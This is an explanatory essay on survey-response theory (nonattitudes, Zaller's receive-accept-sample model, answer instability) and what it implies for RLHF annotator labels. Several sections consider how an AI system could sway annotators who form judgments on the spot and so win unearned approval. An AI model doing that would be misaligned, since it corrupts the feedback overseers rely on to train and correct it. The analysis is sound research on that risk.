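# Survey answers constructed on the spot and what they predict about annotator judgments

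## Survey opinions, preference labels and the question that links them

A constructed answer is one that a person puts together on hearing a question, from the ideas in mind at that moment. A settled opinion is one the person formed earlier and would give again on another day and under another wording. Political scientists have disputed since the 1960s how many survey answers are of each kind. The same question now applies to artificial intelligence (AI), because developers train AI systems on the judgments of annotators, who are paid to say which of two AI outputs is better. Annotators who draw on settled opinions should be hard to sway, but if they make up their minds on the spot, a system that had learned what sways people might win approval that its outputs did not deserve.

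### Two pictures of a survey answer

Opinion surveys rest on the assumption, seldom stated by pollsters, that respondents already hold opinions and report them in their answers. On this standard view, according to *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992), people who say they favour something are "simply describing a preexisting state of feeling favorably toward" it. *How We Do Things with Surveys* (Neblo, Minozzi and Green, 2025) compares the process to a vending machine. The interviewer's question is the code the customer enters, and the machine delivers whatever is in the matching slot. The slot may be empty (a "don't know"), the customer may press the wrong button (a badly written question), or the machine may jam (a misunderstanding). But the method of payment does not affect which item comes out, and details of the interview unrelated to the question's substance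 should not affect the answer either. This model describes a question about the respondent's age reasonably well.

Zaller and Feldman argue that few people have ready-made political opinions at the level of detail that surveys demand. Instead, people have a stock of considerations, meaning reasons for favouring one side of an issue, and these often conflict. Someone asked about defence spending may happen to think of waste at the Pentagon and answer on that basis. They might have given the opposite answer if a foreign threat had come to mind first. What people recall depends partly on chance, recent events and the questionnaire itself.

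The matching image from Neblo and colleagues is an arcade claw crane, which reaches into a jumble of prizes and comes up with a good prize, a piece of junk or nothing. How predictable the catch is depends partly on the jumble. Likewise, a person whose considerations nearly all point one way will give the same answer almost every time, which looks from the outside just like a stored opinion. The predictions of the two pictures therefore differ by degree, most clearly when a person's considerations are few or evenly mixed. In those cases, the claw-crane picture implies that answers will drift from one interview to the next, and that whoever influences which ideas come to mind has some influence over the answer.

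Neblo and colleagues object that both images treat respondents as machines. People also use survey answers to cheer for their party, mock a pollster they suspect of bias, or look like good citizens by claiming to have voted. Annotators likewise give their answers to an employer who pays them, so some labels may reflect what they think the employer wants.

### The Metallic Metals Act

The best-known example of people answering a survey question without having a real opinion dates from 1947, when Sam Gill, a marketing research director, asked Americans about the Metallic Metals Act, a law he had made up. Respondents could say that the act would be a good move for the United States, that it would be good but should be left to the individual states, that it was all right for foreign countries but should not be required at home, or that it had no value at all. They were not given the option of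 saying they had never heard of it. Gill reported in the magazine *Tide* that 70% of respondents claimed an opinion. According to a much later retelling by Gizmodo, more than half of the respondents wanted to leave the act to the states, and about 4% of those who gave an opinion called it worthless.

This is thin evidence. In his article, Gill did not report the size or make-up of his sample, or how hard the interviewers pressed for a reply. The survey researchers Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser looked for documentation in 1981, found none, and concluded that the study should count as an anecdote. Better documented work suggests that a smaller share of people give opinions on fictitious issues. For example, Sturgis and Smith (2010), in *Fictitious issues revisited*, found a "significant minority" of the British public willing to evaluate policy issues that did not exist.

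Nobody can have stored an opinion on a law that never existed, so even a minority who give one show that some survey answers are not reports of stored opinions. Smith (1981), in *Nonattitudes*, a review of the early research, describes three common ways respondents arrive at such an answer. Some mistake the invented thing for a real one. Others guess from the name what it is about and answer from a general leaning; a person who distrusts Washington, for example, might say an imaginary law should be left to the states. Others have no idea what the question means and pick an answer blindly to avoid saying "don't know". Smith found that many of the answers came from guesses about meaning.

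The political scientist Philip Converse coined the word nonattitude for an answer from someone with no opinion on the question, and he thought such answers were close to random. When someone instead guesses from the name of a law, the answer leans toward one side, and a pollster could have changed which side by choosing another name.

### From a choice between two outputs to a trained model

A preference label is an annotator's record of which AI output is better, or of how good a single output is. Typically, the annotator sees a user's request with two responses side by side and chooses one. Suppose the request is for advice on how a small town should regulate holiday lets. One response recommends a cap on numbers, and the other recommends a licence fee. The annotator has never thought about the subject but must still choose. Outputs like these are unfamiliar, meaning that the annotator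 had formed no view on their subject before the task.

Developers use such choices in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, lays out in four steps:

1. Annotators rank outputs by some criterion, such as whether they are harmful.
2. Where several annotators have judged the same output, the developers combine the judgments, for instance by majority.
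3. From the results the developers build a reward model, a second model that can assign a score to any output.
4. They then adjust the language model so that it becomes more likely to produce outputs with high scores.

Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, train the language model directly on the preference data without a separate reward model, but they depend on the labels just as much.

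To get from choices to scores, developers commonly use a formula named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. Write s(A) and s(B) for the scores of two outputs. Then

P(A chosen over B) = exp(s(A)) / [exp(s(A)) + exp(s(B))]

The chance that an annotator chooses A over B equals the exponential of A's score divided by the sum of the exponentials of both scores. This chance depends only on the gap between the scores. A gap of zero gives each output a 50% chance, a gap of 1 in A's favour gives A a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Fitting the reward model means searching for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Each label raises the score of the chosen output and lowers the score of the rejected one, with a larger change when the model had given that choice a low probability.

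The formula describes a case where A is better than B by a fixed amount, but annotators see this difference imperfectly and so sometimes choose B. According to Zaller and Feldman, several of Converse's critics took a similar view of survey answers. They held that citizens have stable "true attitudes" and that their answers fluctuate because of measurement error, which arises when people try to fit an attitude to the vague language of a question. Zaller and Feldman replied that this error makes up half or more of the variation in answers to typical attitude questions, and that nobody had explained what it consisted of.

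The same complaint applies to the Bradley-Terry formula, because different states of mind can produce the same labels. Suppose 60 out of 100 annotators choose A. Perhaps all 100 have a slight and lasting preference for A. Perhaps 60 firmly prefer A and 40 just as firmly prefer B. Or perhaps none of them had any view, and a confident opening sentence led more of them to choose A. In all three cases, a reward model that matched the labels exactly would put the reward gap at about 0.4.

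In *Position*, a paper on what RLHF measures, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) write that this practice assumes that each annotator has a preference, that the task captures it, and that combining many labels recovers the truth when annotators disagree. They accept that these assumptions are reasonable for many tasks, especially when one response is clearly better. They also allow that a person who picks A in 75% of contexts may have a real but weak preference, and that developers can defensibly train on it. They doubt the assumptions for ambiguous, value-laden and unfamiliar material. A richer statistical model could give each annotator a separate noise level, but Ghafouri and colleagues object that, if the wording stays fixed, the model would still place answers that contain no information about a person's values on the same scale as answers that contain some.

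### The ceiling argument and the reply to it

Political persuasion enters as a possible source of reassurance. If people are hard to move in general, then annotators may be hard to move too, and an AI system could not raise its scores much by working on its judges. Spelled out, the ceiling argument runs as follows:

1. Attempts at political persuasion usually move people little, even when professionals design them.
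2. The limit lies mainly in the audience, so greater skill on the persuader's side would not raise it much.
3. Therefore even very capable AI persuaders may face a low ceiling.
4. Annotators are people like any others, so the same ceiling applies when they judge AI outputs.
5. Therefore human approval of AI outputs stays informative: high ratings go mostly to outputs that merit them.

What we are supposed to learn from an annotator's approval depends on the annotator's job. Coyne distinguishes three conceptions of that job. Annotators may extend the designers' own judgments to cases the designers have no time to judge. They may provide evidence, either about facts or about what a community believes. Or they may have authority, as representatives of the public, to decide how the system should behave. A swayed label can be wrong under the first two conceptions, but it is harder to call wrong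 under the third, where the verdict counts because of who gives it. Even then, if the system's own outputs shaped the verdict, the decision came partly from the system that the public was meant to have a say over.

The reply to the ceiling argument accepts that effects in politics are small and disputes that they carry over to annotation:

1. The small effects come from people with settled opinions, often anchored in a predisposition, that is, a lasting value or loyalty such as identification with a party.
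2. Annotators often judge matters on which they have no opinion, and on which no party has told them what to think.
3. In such cases they construct the judgment from whatever considerations are in mind, and the output in front of them supplies many of these.
4. Therefore the results from politics set no ceiling on how far an AI system could move annotators.

If the reply succeeds, it removes a reason for confidence, but showing that AI systems can move annotators' judgments a long way would still require direct evidence.

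The reply depends first on why political persuasion has such small effects. If settled opinions are the cause, the same messages should have visibly larger effects on people without settled opinions. But the effects could also be small because audiences pay little attention or rival campaigns cancel each other out. The difference between settled and unsettled opinions would then explain less than the reply requires. Even so, the ceiling on persuasion would not automatically apply to annotators, because they must read what they judge and no opposing campaign addresses them.

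Constructed judgments must also make up a substantial share of preference labels. An annotator who compares working code with broken code has little to construct. The holiday-lets case is different, and how much of the data resembles it is an empirical question. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that developers are increasingly interested in judgments about values and other abstract qualities. This interest probably raises the share of constructed judgments.

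The most demanding condition is that annotators without a settled opinion can be swayed in the same direction, since unreliable answers alone are not enough. Suppose output A is better than output B by a gap of 2 in the Bradley-Terry model, so that annotators who can tell the difference choose A 88% of the time, but 40 out of every 100 annotators have no view. If those 40 choose at random, A still gets 73% of the labels. The fitted gap shrinks from 2 to about 1, but the order is right, and collecting more labels makes the result more certain. If instead a feature of B unrelated to quality leads all 40 to choose it, A's share drops to 53% and the gap almost disappears. With 50 such annotators, B comes out ahead, and training then favours the worse output. No real feature would sway everyone, but one that sways only some of them still biases the labels toward B, and collecting more labels does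 not remove that bias.

Smith made a similar distinction among survey respondents. Earlier questions should not influence someone who understands nothing of the question and picks at random, because there is no train of thought to influence, but they should especially influence someone who forms a feeling on the spot. The reply therefore depends on annotators forming feelings on the spot. If people without opinions mostly answer at random, as Converse believed, their labels would make the reward model less precise, and a persuader could do very little to change those labels.

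## Converse's nonattitudes and the dispute over unstable answers

In one survey, people who were asked the same questions more than once often gave different answers. Converse took this as evidence that many survey answers are close to random. His critics have mostly accepted his figures on how often answers changed, but they disagree with him about why.

### The panel of 1956, 1958 and 1960

The Survey Research Center at the University of Michigan interviewed the same national sample of American adults in 1956, 1958 and 1960, a design called a panel. In 1964, Converse reported the results for eight policy questions. Most asked respondents to accept or reject a short statement, such as that Washington ought to make sure everybody who wants a job can find one. Others covered federal aid to schools, school desegregation, fair treatment for Black Americans in jobs and housing, economic and military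 aid to other countries, and whether the United States should stay out of the world's problems. The most abstract statement was that the government should leave matters such as electric power and housing to private business.

On a typical question, about 13 out of 20 respondents took the same side in two successive interviews. If everyone had tossed a coin, 10 out of 20 would have. Converse also calculated correlations, which measure how well the first answer predicts the second. A correlation of 0 means the first answer doesn't help predict the second, and 1 means everyone keeps the same place relative to everyone else. According to Smith, the correlations for the policy questions over two years were between about 0.3 and 0.5.

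Party identification was much more stable, with a correlation above 0.7. Converse found this ironic because, in theory, a party exists to bring about the policies its supporters want, so their opinions about policy should outlast their loyalty to the party. Among the policy questions, answers were most stable on school desegregation and fair treatment in jobs, which concerned a group that every respondent could picture, followed closely by guaranteed employment. They were less stable on foreign aid and least stable on electric power and housing. Converse inferred that most people have lasting feelings about visible groups, including parties, and much weaker ones about how government should act.

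Converse also estimated that 18 out of 20 members of Congress would take the same side two years later. He inferred this from how closely politicians' answers matched their votes in Congress. Smith considers this a weak point in the argument, because Converse had no repeated interviews with American politicians and often asked them notably different questions from those he asked the public.

Converse rejected the explanation that people had changed their minds, for two reasons. First, the overall split of opinion hardly moved, so nearly equal numbers would have had to convert in each direction. Second, the correlations did not fall as the gap between interviews grew. If opinions drift, so that each answer depends on the one before, a correlation of 0.4 over two years should shrink to about 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 over four. Yet the 1956 answers predicted the 1960 answers as well as the 1958 answers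 did, so most of what had changed between two interviews had not lasted until the next.

### The black-and-white model

Converse proposed what he called a black-and-white model of the panel. It makes three assumptions:

1. Some people hold a fixed opinion on the issue and give it at every interview.
2. Everyone else has no opinion and picks a side at random each time.
3. Nobody moves from one real opinion to another.

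The model does not specify how large the two groups are, but it makes a prediction that three interviews can test. If 25 of 100 people hold fixed opinions and the other 75 toss a coin at each interview, an average of 37.5 people will change sides between the first and second interviews. These are all coin-tossers, so their second answers should be useless for predicting their third. The other 62.5 people, who gave the same answer twice, are the 25 with fixed opinions and 37.5 coin-tossers who repeated themselves by chance. At the third interview, everyone with a fixed opinion and half of these coin-tossers should repeat their answer, which is about 70% of this group.

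Converse applied the test to the question on electric power and housing, where the correlation between 1956 and 1958 was 0.24. He divided the respondents into those who had changed sides between those years and those who had not. If the model was right, the correlation between the 1958 and 1960 answers would be 0 in the first group and 0.47 in the second. The observed values were 0.004 and 0.49.

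Converse picked this question because he expected it to fit the model. People who understood the dispute over private enterprise in ideological terms were unlikely to change sides, and little happened between 1956 and 1960 to make them reconsider. By contrast, the crisis over integrating a school in Little Rock and revelations of waste in aid programmes gave people reasons to change their minds about desegregation and foreign aid. Private enterprise in the power industry was also remote from most people's lives, so Converse expected many people to answer without having a real opinion.

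The other questions fitted the model less well. For example, Converse gave correlations of 0.07 and 0.35 where the model predicted 0 and 0.47. He supposed that a small "third force" of people had really been converted on these issues. But once a model allows for converts, many different combinations of stable, random and converted people can produce the same results, and Converse acknowledged that no mathematical test could then be decisive. His strict claim that all the change was random therefore applied to only one abstract question, though he thought the others fitted closely enough to make a similar explanation likely.

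Converse called the people with a real opinion on an issue its "issue public". To estimate its size, he excluded everyone whose answers had changed and everyone who had ever admitted to having no opinion. This left less than 20% of the electorate on the power and housing question, and no issue had a clear majority. These publics overlapped only in part. Someone who cared about racial policy might know nothing about foreign aid. On this account, whether someone holds a settled opinion depends on the subject as much as on the person.

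### Two models that give the same agreement

Take a question with two possible answers, asked twice. If a share s of the respondents hold fixed opinions and the rest toss a coin, the test-retest agreement, that is, the share of people who give the same answer both times, is

agreement = s + (1 − s)/2

Now suppose instead that nobody has a fixed opinion and nobody answers blindly. Everyone leans to one side and chooses it with probability p each time, independently of the previous answer. A person then gives the same answer twice either by following the lean both times or by going against it both times:

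agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

With s = 25%, the first formula gives 25% + 37.5% = 62.5%. With p = 75%, the second gives 56.25% + 6.25%, which is also 62.5%. Each formula can produce any level of agreement above 50%. The 65% that Converse found on a typical question would result if 30% of people had fixed opinions and 70% had none, or if everybody had a preference and followed it about 77% of the time.

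A third interview may not distinguish the leaning model from the black-and-white model. Suppose that half of the people lean toward yes and half toward no, and that the fixed opinions in the black-and-white model are also divided equally. Both models then predict that 43.75% of people will give the same answer three times, and they predict the same frequency for every other sequence of answers. Both therefore predict no correlation between the second and third answers of people who changed sides between the first two interviews. Under the leaning model, someone who has said yes once and no once is equally likely to lean either way, so if we know only those two answers, the third is equally likely to be yes or no. The split that impressed Converse would have appeared even if every respondent had a real leaning.

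Four interviews do separate the models, though the share of people who never change is a poor guide:

| Answers over four interviews | 25% fixed, 75% toss a coin | Everyone follows a lean 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| All four the same | 34.4% | 32.0% |
| Three the same, one different | 37.5% | 46.9% |
| Two of each | 28.1% | 21.1% |

The clearest difference is in the middle row, because people with a lean sometimes answer against it. A large panel could detect a gap of that size, but these are only the two simplest possibilities. In a real population some people may have no lean, some a weak one and some a strong one, and a suitable mixture can also reproduce the results of four interviews. Feldman (1989), in *Measuring Issue Preferences*, gave a related reason why twenty years of argument had settled so little. Most analysts had used three-wave panels, which contain too little information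 to test how well either side's model fits.

In a footnote, Converse considered a version of this objection, that his random respondents understood the question but felt pulled equally in both directions. He dismissed it as absurd because the question would have had to leave one group of people certain and everyone else exactly balanced. He wrote that the data could be explained without people who chose a side with a probability of 60% or 80%. He was right, but a population made up entirely of such people could also have produced the same pattern.

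Unstable answers alone therefore do not prove that people have no opinions. Whether they have no opinion or a weak one matters to anyone trying to influence their answers. In the black-and-white example, 75 of 100 people have no view that could resist a persuader, while in the other example all 100 have at least a weak one.

### Vague questions or missing opinions

Converse's critics in the 1970s replied that most of the instability in survey answers was measurement error around stable attitudes. Smith explains that in 1974 John Pierce and Douglas Rose blamed passing moods and circumstances as well as imprecise questions.

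Converse replied that when he worked as an interviewer, respondents had told him, sometimes outright, that their answers meant very little and that they gave them out of courtesy or to avoid looking ignorant. Smith treats this as illustration more than proof, but also thinks that Pierce and Rose claimed too much. Moods and clumsy questions certainly make answers vary, but they may not be the only causes. An analyst who assumes that a stable attitude lies behind every answer will interpret any amount of variation as scatter around that attitude.

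Achen (1975) proposed a statistical model of the survey response that allowed for vagueness in the questions and answer categories. He estimated how much vagueness there was and applied the estimates to the main earlier study. He concluded that nearly all the inconsistency in answers came from vague questions and hardly any from the respondents.

A simplified version shows how the same panel could lead to such a different conclusion. Treat each recorded answer as a true attitude plus an error that is new at each interview. The correlation between two interviews is then

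observed correlation = reliability × correlation between true attitudes

where reliability is the share of the variation in answers that true attitudes account for. Suppose reliability is 0.4 and true attitudes never change. The observed correlation will be 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 over two years, and also over four or twenty. These are the level correlations that Converse had found. He read them as a sign of two groups, one fixed and one random. In the error model, they indicate that everybody's attitude is perfectly stable and that the answers are a poor record of it.

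The calculation does not show where the error comes from. A respondent who tosses a coin adds to the error term just as a badly worded question does. Robert Erikson reanalysed the Michigan panel in 1979 and concluded that the evidence "forces us to reject a literal interpretation of the black-and-white model", as Smith quotes him. That model divides respondents strictly into fixed and random, and rejecting it is a narrower conclusion than Achen's, because people can lack real opinions to varying degrees. Smith came to think of attitudes and nonattitudes as the ends of a continuum. Converse's descriptions of a nonattitude had ranged from a meaningless choice to a hastily formed feeling, and this report counts an answer based on such a feeling as constructed.

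Converse doubted that poor wording explained the unstable answers. The same team had written questions on other subjects that produced consistent answers, and he thought it unlikely that their questions on public policy were much worse. Wording and format do affect reliability, however. In *The Reliability of Survey Attitude Measurement*, Alwin and Krosnick estimated the reliability of 96 attitude questions from five national surveys, each with three rounds of interviews, and found that it was linked to several features of the questions. For example, questions with more answer options tended to be more reliable.

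Averaging answers to many questions also reduces error. In 2008, Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder averaged respondents' answers to large sets of questions on the same broad subject, such as the government's role in the economy, and found that the averages were far more stable than single answers. The averages became more stable as more questions were included, and could approach the stability of party identification.

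The arithmetic of averaging explains why. Suppose a general leaning accounts for 30% of the variation in each answer, and the rest is noise that differs from question to question and from interview to interview. A single question will then have a correlation of 0.30 with itself at a later date. For the average of k such questions the correlation is

k × 0.30 / [1 + (k − 1) × 0.30]

which comes to 0.81 for ten questions and 0.90 for twenty. The noise cancels out and the leaning remains.

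This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that most people answer blindly, because averaging random answers does not produce a stable score, however many are included. But it is weak evidence that people hold a settled view on any single question. A woman who generally distrusts government may give a steady average over twenty economic questions because of that general leaning, even if she had never thought about half of them and worked out each answer as she went. An annotator may likewise have a lasting preference for cautious advice but no view, before the task, on which of two schemes for holiday lets is better.

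### Which people give stable answers

If vague wording were the whole problem, it should affect well-informed and poorly informed respondents about equally. Converse checked how stable answers to a policy question were among people who had raised the controversy it addressed unprompted elsewhere in the interview. The correlations in these small groups were much higher and began to approach those for party identification. The questions evidently worked well enough for people who already cared about the subject. Later researchers compared respondents by general political knowledge, with mixed results.

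Sean Freeder, Gabriel Lenz and Shad Turney argued in 2019 that researchers should measure whether people know which positions go together, meaning which side each party takes on an issue, rather than their general knowledge. In surveys from the United States and Britain, people gave stable answers mainly when they had this knowledge and also agreed with their own party. They concluded that other people's answers were unstable mostly because their opinions were unstable, and that only about 20% to 40% of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues.

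Their estimate is less extreme than Converse's figure for his most abstract question, but it supports his general picture. Measurement error could still explain part of the result, since people who know the parties' positions may also find the questions easier to understand. The condition about party matters most for the ceiling argument. If opinions are stable mainly where people know and share their party's position, there is less reason to expect stability on matters where no party has taken a position.

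Surveys of factual knowledge also suggest that many answers rest on very few considerations. Smith describes a 1956 study by Farber of adults in Champaign-Urbana, Illinois. Between 14% and 47% of people who could not define a term used in a question still gave an opinion on the issue, as did between 62% and 83% of those who did not know a basic fact about it. In a 1970s Gallup poll, 96% of Americans had an opinion on how important it was to balance the federal budget, although 25% did not know whether it was balanced at the time and another 8% wrongly thought it was. People who called a balanced budget very important were less likely to know that the budget was unbalanced (65%) than people who thought it unimportant (85%). A person can sensibly want a balanced budget without knowing whether the current one is balanced, so such ignorance does not prove that they lack an opinion.

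Jennifer Hill and Hanspeter Kriesi (2001) extended Converse's model to allow for three kinds of people: those who keep their opinion, those who waver, and those who change once and stay changed. They applied it to a Swiss panel on measures against pollution. Their results broadly supported Converse's division, and few people made lasting changes. However, models like theirs sort respondents into classes that the researchers defined beforehand, so they cannot establish on their own that the classes are separate kinds of people.

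Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey (2020) applied a simpler test to 183 items from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey whose panels of 2006 to 2014 interviewed people three times. If people change their views and keep the new ones, their second answer should predict their third better than their first does. If they vary around a lasting position, the first and second answers should predict the third about equally well. Most items came closer to the latter pattern, which suggests that Converse's finding was not peculiar to the 1950s. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger people and on prominent public issues. Kiley and Vaisey describe the lasting positions as settled dispositions, but somebody who favors one answer and gives it only 75% of the time would also have a settled disposition, and would still contradict themselves in more than a third of repeated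 interviews.

### The same question twice within minutes

Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, describe a practical difficulty with using panels to measure instability. Respondents need to have forgotten their first answer, and nothing that bears on the question can have happened in the meantime. A longer gap between interviews helps with forgetting but gives relevant events more time to occur. Some people also drop out between interviews, and if the less consistent ones are more likely to leave, a panel will make the public look more stable than it is.

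Jenke and King avoided most of this by asking the same question twice in one sitting. Respondents usually chose between two imaginary political candidates, shown side by side and described by a list of attributes. After several comparisons with different attributes, they saw the original pair again. Hardly anybody could have dropped out or learned anything relevant in so short a time, and respondents did not seem to notice the repetition. In earlier research with the same method, none of 9,472 people mentioned it.

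Across 53 such surveys, an average of 23% of respondents contradicted themselves. Jenke and King found a similar level in a panel from Elmira, New York, where interviewers asked people about their voting intentions twice, a month apart, in 1948. They could only place the share who changed their answers between 11% and 33%, because they did not know how the people who dropped out would have answered. If almost a quarter of answers can change within minutes, when people are unlikely to have really changed their minds, much of the change in panels with two-year gaps may not reflect real changes of mind either.

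The agreement formulas also apply here. An instability of 23% would result if 54% of respondents had fixed preferences and 46% tossed a coin, or if everyone followed a preference about 87% of the time. Jenke and King favour something like the second account. They think human choice contains an irreducible random element, so a person who chooses one option with probability p will contradict themselves with probability 2p(1 − p) when asked twice, even with a clear preference and a well-made question.

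To test this, they told respondents what to believe. In one experiment, people read that Candidate A had a 75% chance of being the better choice for them and for the country, and then voted in four separate contests on that information alone. Voting for A every time gives the best chance of being right in each contest, but 45% of respondents did not do so. Across eight such experiments, some of which first checked that people had understood the instructions, an average of 50.5% did not consistently choose the option more likely to be better. Psychologists call this probability matching, where people who think an option has a 75% chance of being better choose it about 75% of the time. Two answers given this way agree in 62.5% of cases, as in the leaning model above.

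The experiments show that people can give inconsistent answers even when they know which option is more likely to be better. They are less informative about why someone would contradict themselves on foreign aid, because respondents may have split their votes deliberately, to hedge or for variety. One of the eight experiments measured how people divided ten votes within a single election.

Jenke and King also tested whether better wording would make answers more stable. They compared older questions from the American National Election Studies with versions that experts had improved, for instance by removing a double question. Instability rose slightly for two questions and fell slightly for two others, and none of the differences was statistically significant. This is evidence against careless wording being the main cause of instability. But instability varied greatly with the difficulty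 of the question. Almost nobody changed their answer about their gender, whereas 53% changed their answer to a long question asking them to place themselves on a seven-point scale of environmental regulation.

That last figure need not contradict Alwin and Krosnick's finding that questions with more options are more reliable, because the two measures are different. Jenke and King count any change of answer as unstable, even a move from point 5 to point 6, but such a small move barely lowers a correlation.

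Attention also affected consistency. When Jenke and King gave people only two seconds to choose between the candidates, about half contradicted themselves, which is the rate expected from random answers. With six seconds, the share fell to 26%. In a separate comparison without time limits, instability levelled off at about 22% once people had spent roughly ten seconds on the question. People who said they had been very preoccupied with personal worries before the survey were 13 percentage points less consistent than people who had not been.

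Jenke and King conclude that people have clear preferences on many major issues and do not form them on a whim. They base this on the large body of research that has found systematic patterns in survey answers, and on the frequent failure of attempts to change people's minds. Their measurements of instability do not establish it. It would be circular to use the failure of persuasion to show that people's preferences are real and then use those preferences to explain the failure. Preferences on major political issues are also weak evidence about matters that respondents have never considered. Jenke and King note that lasting dispositions would look the same in their data as judgments formed when needed, including judgments that average whatever considerations come to mind. Their main task is close to the second case, because nobody can have formed an opinion about an imaginary candidate before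 the survey.

In a further experiment, Jenke and King placed the same prompt before both appearances of the question, suggesting for example that voters should prefer candidates of a certain age or with certain personal qualities. If people contradict themselves because they happen to have different ideas in mind each time, giving them the same idea twice should have made them more consistent. The prompts made almost no difference to consistency, but they did shift the answers to individual questions. If a prompt leads someone to choose the same candidate both times, that person appears perfectly consistent. Repeating a question under the same conditions therefore measures how much answers vary but cannot reveal an influence that is present every time.

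## Zaller's model of how a survey answer is assembled

To find influences that repeated questions miss, researchers need a model of how people form answers and where outside messages can affect them. The political scientist John Zaller proposed one, the receive-accept-sample (RAS) model, in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). In this model, people receive messages about politics, accept some of them as considerations, and sample from these when an interviewer asks a question. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (2012), Zaller credited the main ideas to earlier researchers and described his 1992 book as mainly a work of organisation.

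### From a radio speech to an answer

The model has four axioms, which a course handout, *John Zaller's RAS Model*, lists on one page. In plainer words they are:

1. Reception: the more closely people follow an issue, the more likely they are to come across messages about it and understand them.
2. Resistance: people tend to resist arguments that conflict with their predispositions, but only if they know enough to see the conflict.
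3. Accessibility: the more recently a person has thought about a consideration, the more quickly they can recall it or something related to it.
4. Response: people answer a survey question by averaging the considerations that come to mind at that moment.

In an article published the same year, Zaller and Feldman keep the accessibility and response axioms and add an ambivalence axiom, which states that most people hold opposing considerations on most issues and so could decide either way. The reception and resistance axioms suggest that this happens because people who do not notice that a message conflicts with their general outlook will accept messages from both sides.

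Imagine a woman who usually votes Republican and resents high taxes but pays little attention to politics. She hears a senator on the radio calling for more federal money for schools. If she changes the station or cannot follow the argument, the speech has no effect on her. If she listens and understands, she could object that more spending fits badly with her dislike of taxes. But she does not recognise the senator as a Democrat or connect school funding with the dispute over the size of government. The argument sounds reasonable, so she accepts it. She now has one reason to favour more spending and another to favour less, and she may never notice that they conflict.

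Months later, an interviewer asks her whether the government should cut services to save money or provide more of them at greater cost. If the call comes in April, when Americans file their income tax returns, she will probably think of taxes first and favour cuts. If she has just seen a news report about teachers losing their jobs, she may remember the senator's argument and ask for more services. Zaller illustrates the model with these same two occasions. In both cases, she has no answer ready before she hears the question, though she is not lying or answering blindly.

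There are therefore two ways to influence her. One is to give her a new consideration, as the senator did. *Basic processes of "attitude change"*, a chapter of Zaller's 1992 book, describes attitude change as a shift in the balance of a person's considerations, which permanently alters how likely they are to give each answer. The other way is to remind her of something she already believes, as the tax deadline did. She learned nothing new about taxes from it, and its effect on her answers will fade as she thinks about other things.

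### Why moderately informed people can change most

A person can resist a message only if it conflicts with one of their predispositions and they know enough to see the conflict. The woman in the car had such a predisposition but didn't know enough to see that the message conflicted with it. Someone who knows every senator's party but has no political loyalties or strong values can't resist the message either, because they have no predisposition that it conflicts with.

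Knowledge also makes people more likely to receive a message, which gives it more chance to persuade them. The table uses invented percentages to show how reception and resistance might combine among people whose predispositions run against a message.

| | Least informed | Moderately informed | Best informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive the message | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Accept it, if they receive it | 90% | 70% | 20% |
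| Receive and accept it | 9% | 35% | 18% |

The least informed people would believe almost anything they heard, but they hear very little. The best informed hear nearly everything and reject most of what comes from the other side. People in the middle hear a fair amount and often don't recognise which side it comes from, so their opinions change the most.

This pattern depends on how widely the message spreads. If everyone received it, acceptance alone would determine who changed, and the least informed would change most, at 90%. In the model, political messages might have small effects for two opposite reasons: some people resist them and others never receive them.

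Zaller's best evidence comes from opinion about the Vietnam War. Between 1964 and 1966, moderately informed liberals became more supportive of the war, while highly informed liberals turned against it. Pro-war messages were still more prominent, and only people who followed politics closely were picking up liberal leaders' new opposition. If liberals had simply been working out their own views at different speeds, the two groups would have had no reason to move in opposite directions. Zaller found similar patterns in the 1984 contest between Gary Hart and Walter Mondale for the Democratic presidential nomination, and among voters who crossed party lines to support a sitting member of Congress.

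More recent surveys also suggest that well-informed people often follow their party. Michael Tesler, who supplied Zaller with the data, compared answers about the federal budget deficit from 2007, under the Republican George W. Bush, and 2011, under the Democrat Barack Obama. In 2007 Democrats were more likely than Republicans to call the deficit very important, but in 2011 the reverse was true. The partisan gap was largest among the best informed, who had the most knowledge to judge the deficit for themselves.

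The political scientist Cindy Kam objected that the model portrays citizens as too passive, since experiments show that people engaged with a subject can argue against a message on its merits. Zaller agreed that they can, but doubted that they do so often enough in politics for the model to include it. Surveys taken at a single moment cannot settle the disagreement, because well-informed partisans who reasoned from shared values could give the same answers as those who followed their leaders.

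The model is also flexible enough to fit awkward results. In 2002 even some highly informed Republicans opposed invading Iraq, although a Republican president and nearly all Republicans in Congress supported it. Zaller showed that the model could reproduce this pattern "rather easily", but conceded that it did not really explain anything in such a case. He put more weight on cases like Vietnam, where the balance of messages changed over time.

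### How far one new reason moves an answer

Zaller and Feldman give the example of two people who each answer from a single consideration. For one person, 80% of the considerations in mind favour the liberal side, which in American usage means the left. For the other, 20% do. Over many interviews, the first will give the liberal answer 80% of the time and the second 20% of the time. In general, if someone holds L liberal and C conservative considerations and is equally likely to recall any of them,

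P(liberal answer) = L / (L + C)

This is the model from the previous section, in which each person has a lean and follows it with probability p. The formula also shows where p comes from, and therefore what could change it.

A person with one consideration on each side of an issue gives the liberal answer 50% of the time, and so does a person with ten on each side. If each accepts one new liberal consideration, the first person's probability of giving the liberal answer rises 17 points to 67% (2/3), while the second person's rises only 2 points to 52% (11/21).

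The person with more considerations will often know more about politics too, and so be more likely to reject the argument. Suppose, for illustration, that the first person accepts it with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.3. The expected shifts are then 0.9 × 16.7 = 15 points and 0.3 × 2.4 = 0.7 points, a ratio of 21 to 1. Resistance accounts for a factor of three and the larger stock of considerations for a factor of seven. So even without resistance, if people had already thought a lot about a subject, their answers would be hard to change.

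Before the argument reached them, these two people would each have contradicted themselves in half of all repeated interviews, so test-retest agreement would not distinguish them, even though one is seven times as easy to move as the other. To learn how far a message could shift someone, a researcher therefore has to find out how many considerations that person already holds, as well as how often their answers change.

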